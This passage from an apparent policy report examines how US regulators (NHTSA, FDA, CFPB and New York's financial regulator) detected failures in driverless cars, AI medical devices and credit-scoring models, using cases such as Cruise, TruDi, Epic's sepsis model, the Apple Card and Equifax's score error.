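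NHTSA also combined scattered reports to detect a pattern that no single driver could have seen. Several of the incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. The agency investigated it with the state's police and transport authority, and Tesla has since taken action at that intersection.

Complaints probably won't work as well for driverless cars. A Tesla owner behind the wheel sees the car run a red light. When an empty Waymo passes a school bus, the only witnesses are outside it, and they may not know that NHTSA takes complaints from people who don't own the vehicle. The agency had received no complaints about Waymo and school buses when it opened that investigation.

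### How slowly a pattern can emerge

The longest delay concerned Autopilot, an older and simpler Tesla driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after identifying eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) records that most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes with warnings such as flashing lights, flares or cones. The eleven crashes injured 17 people and killed one.

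The first of the eleven crashes happened in January 2018. One more followed that year, then two in 2019, three in 2020 and four in the first seven months of 2021. Each could have looked like ordinary driver inattention, and before June 2021 no standing order required Tesla to report them. It is hard to say when a reasonable investigator should have seen a pattern, but two or three crashes a year among hundreds of thousands of cars is weak evidence of one.

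After NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, the Standing General Order gave it far more evidence. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes. Of these, 446 had happened over more than four and a half years, while NHTSA learned of the other 510 through the order in about one year. It excluded 377 of the 956 because the evidence was unclear, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people.

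For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. The drivers had evidently stopped watching the road, even though they met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. NHTSA also sent questions to other carmakers, tested their systems, and concluded that Tesla was an outlier in combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver. A regulator without authority over the whole industry would have struggled to make that comparison.

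The 510 crash reports led to much the same conclusions as the earlier cases. They strengthened the case for the recall Tesla filed in December 2023, but they didn't reveal the failure. NHTSA opened a query into the recall's remedy in April 2024, a much faster check than Waymo's school-bus fix received.

The table shows what prompted each investigation, quoting NHTSA's "Prompted By" line where there is one. "VOQs" are owner complaints and "SGO" is the Standing General Order. The table omits the recall queries, which grew out of earlier investigations.

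| Investigation | Opened | "Prompted By" | Earliest dated event | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot at emergency scenes | 13 August 2021 | No such line | 22 January 2018 | About 3 years 7 months |
| Tesla FSD in reduced visibility | 17 October 2024 | "Standing General Order (SGO) Incident Reports" | 28 November 2023 | 324 days |
| Tesla FSD traffic violations | 7 October 2025 | "VOQs, Standing General Order (SGO) reports and media reports" | None given | Unknown |
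| Waymo and school buses | 17 October 2025 | "Media Reports" | 22 September 2025 | 25 days |
| Waymo collision with a child | 28 January 2026 | "SGO Report" | 23 January 2026 | 5 days |

Five investigations are too few to give a meaningful average lag, and the cases differ. One collision with a child outside a school is enough to justify an investigation, but one Tesla hitting a parked fire engine is not obviously different from the many crashes that human drivers cause. Waymo also owns its cars and monitors them closely, so it usually knows what they have done. The lag for school buses was short in large part because somebody happened to film the Atlanta car and a news organisation ran the story.

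### Late and missing reports

Most of the 324-day lag in the visibility case passed before NHTSA received Tesla's report. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, Tesla submitted its report 212 days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation 112 days after that. The order's deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash, so a company that finds out late can report late without breaking the rule.

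Carmakers can be late to learn of crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data over a mobile connection, which fails if there is no signal or if the crash breaks the antenna. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Some other carmakers mainly wait for customers to file claims, so Tesla may well know more about its crashes than they do. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

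By October 2025, NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 100 Tesla reports that might be late, including many on crashes from several months or more earlier. At least one of these reports was also evidence in the visibility investigation. NHTSA asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash and whether system outages had affected its reporting.

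The letter also shows how haphazardly a manufacturer can learn of a crash. Tesla's stated sources for its reports included an employee's verbal notification, a customer's data privacy request and the NTSB. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency knew about from an article in *The Independent*. NHTSA had set up mandatory reporting partly to avoid relying on the press, but it was again relying on the press, this time to check the reporting system.

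Tesla's reporting delays make the crash data less useful for spotting new failures. If reports on similar crashes arrive months apart, the pattern will appear later than it should, and a count of recent reports will make the cars look safer than they are. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a manufacturer with better monitoring will report more crashes than one that rarely hears about them. Some of the delays may have innocent technical causes, and an audit does not establish that Tesla broke the rules.

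### The Cruise crash: a report that left out the main fact

A company can also file a report on time but leave out the most important facts. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

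After a collision, Cruise's software pulled the car over with a person trapped underneath. Pulling over is normally right after a minor collision because it clears the road. As with the school buses, the software moved the car out of the way when it should have stayed still. Testing whether the car braked for pedestrians or pulled over after a crash wouldn't have revealed this.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Employees tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection disrupted it, and they didn't tell the officials what it showed. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order described the collision but omitted the dragging.

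The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the complete footage from Cruise on 13 October. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the department the full video at their first meeting. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision.

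The reporting trigger worked as intended, since the crash was plainly reportable and Cruise reported it. But the order relied on the company to describe what had happened, and Cruise left out the new failure. A regulator reading only the written account would have seen a known hazard, a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked in front of a car, and might reasonably have concluded that the robotaxi could have done little about it. It helped that more than one agency had an interest in the crash and that officials talked to each other. This supports Gikay's argument that several regulators are safer than one, even though they all oversaw the same industry.

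The fines against Cruise totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on the company by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500. In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required additional reporting. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer carry passengers without a driver in its most important city. A company deciding how much to disclose in a crash report therefore has more to fear from the agency that issues its permits than from the one that collects the reports.

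## What did medical device regulators catch in AI software?

The FDA's reporting rules for medical devices cover more than NHTSA's order on crashes. A device company must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Even so, the FDA's files contain few clear accounts of AI software making a bad prediction. In one of the two best-known cases, Reuters journalists found a pattern in reports the agency already held. In the other, hospital researchers found a weakness in a program by comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes.

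### How AI software reaches the market

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, although in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians. In 1995 the FDA authorized its first AI devices, two systems that screened for cervical cancer. Its list of AI devices now has at least 1,357 entries, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

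Most of these devices took a route called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, but doesn't have to run a trial on patients. The earlier product may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older one. Gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one product to the next. A separate route for novel devices, called De Novo, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

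Everhart, a specialist in device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices often cite earlier products that had no AI. This comparison is a poor way to find new kinds of failure, because the older product's known problems are unlikely to include those that come from learning from data. The version in use may also differ from the one regulators cleared. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software updates.

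With so little testing before sale, the FDA depends heavily on what it learns afterwards. Manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions, and deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They normally have 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, and clinicians can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The rules treat poor design, bad labeling and user error as possible factors in a reportable event, so a company can't ignore an injury just because the software ran as written.

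### Why a wrong prediction often leaves no report

Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* to show why nobody can call a single prediction a malfunction. An 80% chance of disease is also a 20% chance of no disease. If the program gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 were ill, it would be badly wrong, but only someone with all 100 results could tell, and a device report describes one event.

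Simple yes-or-no errors are also hard for a single clinician to recognize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program missed 10% of tumors when the FDA cleared it and now misses 20%. If a radiologist scans 20 patients with tumors in a year, the program would miss about four of the tumors instead of two. But a program that still missed only 10% would miss four or more in about 13% of years, so the radiologist would have little reason for alarm. Across 1,000 such patients, misses would rise from about 100 to about 200, an increase that chance could not plausibly explain. The radiologist also learns of a miss only if the tumor is found later, perhaps at another hospital.

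The clinician's role in the decision also hides errors. If a doctor spots a bad recommendation and ignores it, nobody gets hurt and there is probably nothing to report. If the doctor follows it, the misdiagnosis is recorded as the doctor's. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly protect them. A doctor persuaded by the software is unlikely to report it. Doctors who find a program useless may stop looking at it, and as Babic and colleagues point out, poor usability is not ordinarily a reportable problem.

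Anyone who did suspect a wider problem would have trouble reporting it on the form, which sorts events into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. The form has no category for poor performance in a particular group of patients, or for drift, a decline in accuracy because the patients, or the relationship between their characteristics and a disease, changed after the program was trained. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a skin cancer program that responds to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. It would wrongly flag harmless moles more often in paler patients, but each false alarm would look like an ordinary mistake.

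Drift happens in practice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a prediction model used across the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Over time its false positives increased, and a smaller share of the patients it flagged had the condition. Researchers could see this because they had results from the whole system.

Some AI errors do reach MAUDE, especially if a user can see them. Users can notice a wrong label by looking at the ultrasound image, which they can't do with a wrong percentage. One report alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, was mislabeling fetal structures and associating them with the wrong body parts. The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate any safety issue.

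### What the MAUDE reports contain

Babic and colleagues made the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices after sale. They linked AI devices cleared from 2010 through 2023 to reports in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse event database, which yielded 823 devices and 943 reports. Two types of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%).

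Most reports about the laboratory system said it had misidentified a microbe, often because its reference library was limited. Reports about the glucose meter mostly concerned wrong readings, and many involved a user mistake, such as using an expired test strip. A device without AI could have either problem. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate failure rates from the counts.

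About 91% of the reports described malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Only two recorded a death, and in both cases the report's text suggested that the device wasn't responsible. In another report, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, whose software analyzes heart scans, and later had serious chest pain and needed urgent care. The company reported an injury, but after investigating, it blamed one of its own human analysts. HeartFlow arguably reported more than it had to, which makes the injury count a poor guide to what the software did.

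A small number of reports can also be misleading. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient suffered a severe outcome, but another such failure could cause one. An analyst who ranked products by number of reports would put this platform near the bottom.

Many reports lack basic facts. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. The location was missing from all 943 AI reports. It is usually missing for other devices too, but the gap matters more for AI because a program can work well in one hospital and badly in another. An analyst could not use the location field to tell whether all the reports about a program came from the same hospital.

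### Recalls, and what they leave out

Two recent studies looked at recalls of AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until the end of August 2024 and modeled time to recall. Its recall data came from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

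| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorization to recall |
| Clinical evidence and recalls | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Risk of recall 1.39 times as high if information on clinical studies was missing (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

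The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of AI devices. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices went through their first year without a recall. They also counted a recall that covered three devices as three events, so their 182 events overstate the number of separate problems. Still, the share of recalls that came in the first year was about twice the figure for all 510(k) devices, which suggests that some problems could have been found before sale.

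Both studies suggest a link between weak clinical evidence and recalls, but the second is much less certain because its interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. In the raw figures, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. The gap shrinks once the model adjusts for other features. For example, products that combine software with hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone (12.1% against 2.1%).

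These figures don't measure how well the FDA detects failures, because a recall shows only that somebody found a problem, and neither study recorded who. NHTSA, by contrast, usually states in its investigation documents what prompted the investigation. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries, and for 22 of the 43 recalled devices they found nothing in either. Only 14 had a matching MAUDE report. The researchers matched records by company and product name, so they may have missed some, but many recalls seem to have begun with something other than a public report, perhaps a company's own tests or a customer's call.

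Recall counts can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. If two companies sell programs with the same flaw and only one checks its results, only that company will have a recall. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Having more customers and better complaint departments might produce the same pattern.

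Some recalls have little to do with AI. In 27 of the 182 events, the manufacturer gave a physical or biochemical hazard as the cause. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. A manufacturer that notices falling accuracy and retrains its model through such an update may have caught the kind of failure this report is about, but the count would not include it.

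The recall data are more useful for judging what happens after a failure is discovered. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. An open recall means that the formal process has not finished, though patients may no longer be using the faulty product.

### TruDi: a pattern in the FDA's own files

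TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

By then, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case a surgeon reportedly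 punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in another cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from a patient's nose. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients are suing in Texas. One alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before building it into TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order protects some of the evidence.

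Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi during operations in which something went wrong. It sees "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. The company is right about what the reports can prove, since the FDA warns that they often lack detail, may describe the same incident more than once and can't establish blame on their own.

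The increase is still large enough to need explaining. Reports rose from eight in three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in about four years, or about 25 a year, which is roughly nine times the earlier rate. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation may not have changed. Publicity about the lawsuits could also have prompted extra reports. MAUDE's report counts don't include the number of operations or the software version used in each, and both would help explain the increase.

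A regulator can inquire without proof of cause. If the FDA had automatically compared reports from before and after each major software change, TruDi would have stood out. That comparison requires reliable links between reports and software versions, and Sebin and Karaman Sebin say the existing links are incomplete. The agency may have noticed the pattern anyway. Reuters mentions no FDA action on TruDi, but a health department spokesperson said the agency doesn't discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters. The detection lag is therefore unknown.

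Across the wider set of products on the FDA's AI list, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Journalists could hardly have collected this evidence themselves. They had it because of reporting rules and the public MAUDE database, so the sector regime deserves some of the credit even if its staff didn't make the comparison.

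The FDA may now have fewer people who can find failures in AI devices. One unit of AI scientists had grown to about 40 by early 2025, then lost about 15 to layoffs and departures. Its staff had tried to "break" models and checked whether performance declined over time, so they could find failures without waiting for a report. A second unit, which worked on policy for AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. The health department says the FDA still applies the same rigorous standards and is recruiting. But the main argument for sector regulators is their expertise, which an agency can lose quickly when staff leave.

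### The Epic sepsis model: a failure that outside researchers found

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour's delay in treatment increases the risk of death. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis. The model became one of the most widely used of its kind. Hospitals used the first version without FDA clearance, so no official had reviewed evidence that it worked before it began scoring patients.

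Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

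The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below what the company had reported.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version at different hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good). Differences in method may explain some of this range. But if the model worked in some hospitals and failed in others, satisfied users at one hospital would have had no reason to suspect problems elsewhere.

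No single nurse or doctor could have produced the Michigan figures, because staff learn to ignore false alerts, and a missed case looks like a patient who became ill without warning. The researchers needed the scores and outcomes of tens of thousands of patients, and enough independence to publish unfavorable results. Their method was also slow. The study came out in June 2021, 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered, and the model had been scoring patients throughout the study period.

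Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed formula everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own data. Researchers again did the checking. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four large US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, but performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff still received a great many alerts, most of them false. The study recommends that every hospital test the model locally.

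Poor performance in a new hospital is a well-known weakness of prediction models, so the Epic case isn't strictly a novel failure. That makes it more worrying as a test of detection, because statisticians knew what to look for and the evidence was in hospital computers, yet it took a voluntary academic study to reveal the problem.

### Software outside the FDA's remit

The 2016 law exempts software that helps clinicians make decisions if it meets all four of these criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

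1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

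Programs that advise patients directly are still devices. So is software that raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition, and the guidance gives sepsis as an example. The stated reason is that someone responding to an emergency has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm like Epic's would therefore fall under the FDA's authority today.

The FDA loosened its policy on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA's 2022 guidance set conditions that the law didn't support. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA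 no longer intends to enforce the requirements of device law.

This policy covers a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It also covers programs that recommend a particular antibiotic or estimate the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains under active oversight. But at a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that not every prediction about the next 24 hours is too urgent for the exemption, and that use in acute care does not by itself make a program a device.

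Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's January announcements "a significant shift", while officials at the briefing stressed that the four legal criteria had not changed. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

The new policy affects detection because the duty to report malfunctions and injuries is part of device law. If a heart-risk program covered by the policy began to underestimate the danger for women, its maker would have no reporting duty that the FDA intends to enforce. The agency might still hear about the problem from a doctor or researcher, as it could have with Epic's model, but it would have given up the only reporting channel it controls.

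The exemption relies on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. The FDA recognizes that people trust automated advice too readily, especially under pressure, and asks developers to describe their data, methods and test results in plain language. Those descriptions may help a doctor notice that a program was never tested on patients like the one being treated, but the doctor won't learn from them that accuracy has fallen since the tests. The study of 457 clinicians also suggests that explanations do little to help clinicians catch even the errors in front of them.

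The FDA has not settled its approach to generative AI, which produces text or images. Its officials said in March that a large language model could qualify for the exemption if it let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to ask how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after sale. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 responses. General health chatbots, which patients consult without a clinician present, are even harder to fit into rules built around a device and its intended use.

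## What did financial regulators catch in credit scoring?

A single refused loan, like a single wrong diagnosis, is weak evidence about the model behind it, but examiners at American financial regulators can obtain a lender's records on all its applicants and test the model on them. They have found problems this way that no applicant could have noticed. Angry customers, an advocacy group's experiment and a company's own staff revealed other problems. In 2026 the CFPB withdrew the legal rule that much of this testing relied on.

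### How errors come to light under US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. The detailed rules are in Regulation B. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a summary of examiners' findings, lenders must give the reasons they actually used, and can't excuse themselves by saying their model is too complicated to explain.

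The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers credit bureaus such as Equifax, which collect people's borrowing records and sell reports and scores to lenders. A bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

Neither law generally requires a lender to tell a regulator that its model has failed. A lender that finds its model has been refusing people for a bad reason can usually correct it without reporting the problem, whereas carmakers must report serious crashes and device makers must report dangerous malfunctions.

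Consumers report many errors, but mostly to the credit bureaus, so a regulator that reads only its own complaints sees a small part of the evidence. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which settled the agency's case against the company. Clyburn (2022), a US congressman, reported that in each year from 2019 to 2021 the national credit bureaus received at least 22 times as many disputes as the CFPB received complaints about credit reporting.

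Companies that hold dispute records may not look for patterns in them. The CFPB found that when Equifax handled a dispute, it had no process for considering whether the lender that supplied the data had systemic problems. Customers who used Equifax's website had to choose from descriptions that covered less than a quarter of the company's internal dispute codes. Equifax had no code for an error that came back after the company had deleted it. The FDA's form for device problems has similar gaps. Equifax settled without admitting or denying these findings, and the order requires it to track which lenders generate illogical answers and repeated disputes.

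### Why no applicant can see disparate impact

Deliberate discrimination is known as disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a lender applies the same rule to everyone but the rule disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. As Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains, lawyers test for it with three questions:

1. Does the model cause disproportionate harm to a protected group?
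2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender's current model uses where they went to college as an input. An alternative model leaves this out and predicts defaults equally well.

| | Group A | Group B |
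|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved by the current model | 700 (70%) | 550 (55%) |
| Approved by the alternative model | 690 (69%) | 620 (62%) |

If both groups had the same chance of approval under the current model, a gap of 150 would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. The gap alone doesn't make the model unlawful, since the groups may differ in income or debts. But the current model is hard to defend because the alternative approves 70 more people from Group B with no loss of accuracy.

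No applicant could work this out. The current model refuses 450 people from Group B. Even if the alternative would approve 70 of them, along with everyone in the group whom the current model approves, a refused applicant who knew all about the flaw would have only about a 16% chance of being one of the 70. Comparing results with a few others would not help much either. Among 20 applicants from each group, the current model would approve about 14 from Group A and 11 from Group B, and luck alone would produce a gap of three or more about 40% of the time.

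A lender has enough applicants to detect the gap between groups, but it may not know which group each applicant belongs to. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race on consumer loans other than mortgages, so analysts have to estimate it, often from surnames and addresses.

### What examiners found inside credit models

In January 2025 the CFPB described its examinations of credit card and auto lenders that used scoring models, some of them built with machine learning. Some of the auto lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs, including many that lenders have not traditionally used. Having so many inputs makes it hard to monitor whether any of them, alone or in combination, acts as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. The lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before using them, and they kept any input that seemed to add accuracy without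 measuring how much it added.

At the card lenders, examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared disproportionately badly in both approvals and pricing. They then used open-source software to search for fairer versions of the models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully and predict about as well. These versions used the same type of algorithm and credit strategy as the originals, so at least some of the disparity seems to have come from how the lenders built their models.

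The examiners also looked at the notices that auto lenders sent to applicants they had refused. The lenders had not checked whether their methods for selecting the reasons they gave for refusal were accurate. Applicants can't check this either, because a wrong reason may look as plausible as the right one. The CFPB had warned lenders about this problem in 2022, so it was no longer novel, but it took an inspection to establish that these lenders had it.

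The CFPB's account mentions no complaint, news story or company report that led to these findings, which makes this one of the clearest examples in any of the three industries of a regulator detecting a software problem instead of responding to one. To do this, the bureau needed access to the data and the expertise of the data scientists and software engineers it had recruited to work alongside its examiners and lawyers.

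Outsiders can't tell how long the problems went undetected, because the CFPB doesn't name the lenders or say when they began using the models. They also can't count the lenders, because the CFPB uses the plural even for a single lender. The agency directed the lenders to test their models and search for fairer alternatives. When it published the findings, its examiners were still reviewing some of the lenders' responses.

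### The Apple Card: customers who could compare results

Most borrowers never see anyone else's credit decision, but married couples often see each other's. In November 2019, customers complained on social media that the three-month-old Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men. Software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation that month into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, Banking Dive reports.

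The department investigated for 16 months and analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. It found no unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. The department noted that people who borrow only as authorized users of a spouse's account may wrongly believe they have the same credit profile as the spouse.

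The complaints therefore brought a quick response, though the department's findings indicate that they were largely a false alarm. They still led the department to find poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, and led the companies to change a policy that had made customers wait six months to appeal their credit terms.

Comparing men and women with similar credit characteristics can't show whether those characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage. New York's Department of Financial Services recognized this, and Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) quotes its warning that the data behind a model "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes."

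In October 2024 Goldman and Apple agreed to pay more than $89 million after the CFPB said they had mishandled Apple Card disputes and misled customers about interest-free payment plans (Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024)). The public had suspected the card's scoring algorithm, but the costlier failure was in customer service.

### Equifax: wrong scores from correct records

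On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some inputs to a score, such as the age of a person's oldest account or the number of credit inquiries in the past month, depend on the current date. After the change, the server calculated some of these inputs from a fixed date. The scoring models then ran normally on the wrong inputs. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code into a live system.

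The error lasted until 8 April according to the CFPB, or 6 April according to Equifax. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Equifax (2022) reported fewer than 300,000 shifts of at least 25 points, presumably including scores that were too high.

Consumers had almost no chance of noticing the error. It changed their scores but not the records in their credit reports, so someone who was refused a loan could have checked the report and found nothing to dispute. The hundreds of thousands of disputes Equifax received each month were therefore of little use for finding this failure. State data breach laws would have required Equifax to notify the same people if their records had been stolen, but no comparable law covered a miscalculated score.

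Equifax discovered the error itself in March 2022 and fixed it about three weeks after the error began, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024). Lenders did not hear about it until May, as National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* reported. On 1 June Fannie Mae (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, warned that the error might have affected about 12% of scores based on Equifax data during the period. National coverage followed in August, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax had provided inaccurate scores on millions of people, according to Fortune (2022).

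In January 2023 the CFPB told Equifax that its enforcement staff would investigate the error, according to the company's annual report for 2024. The detection lag was therefore about ten months. The error had been national news for five months by then, so the CFPB was responding to a known failure. The CFPB had also been investigating how Equifax handled disputes since December 2021, which shows that a regulator can miss a server bug even at a company it is already investigating.

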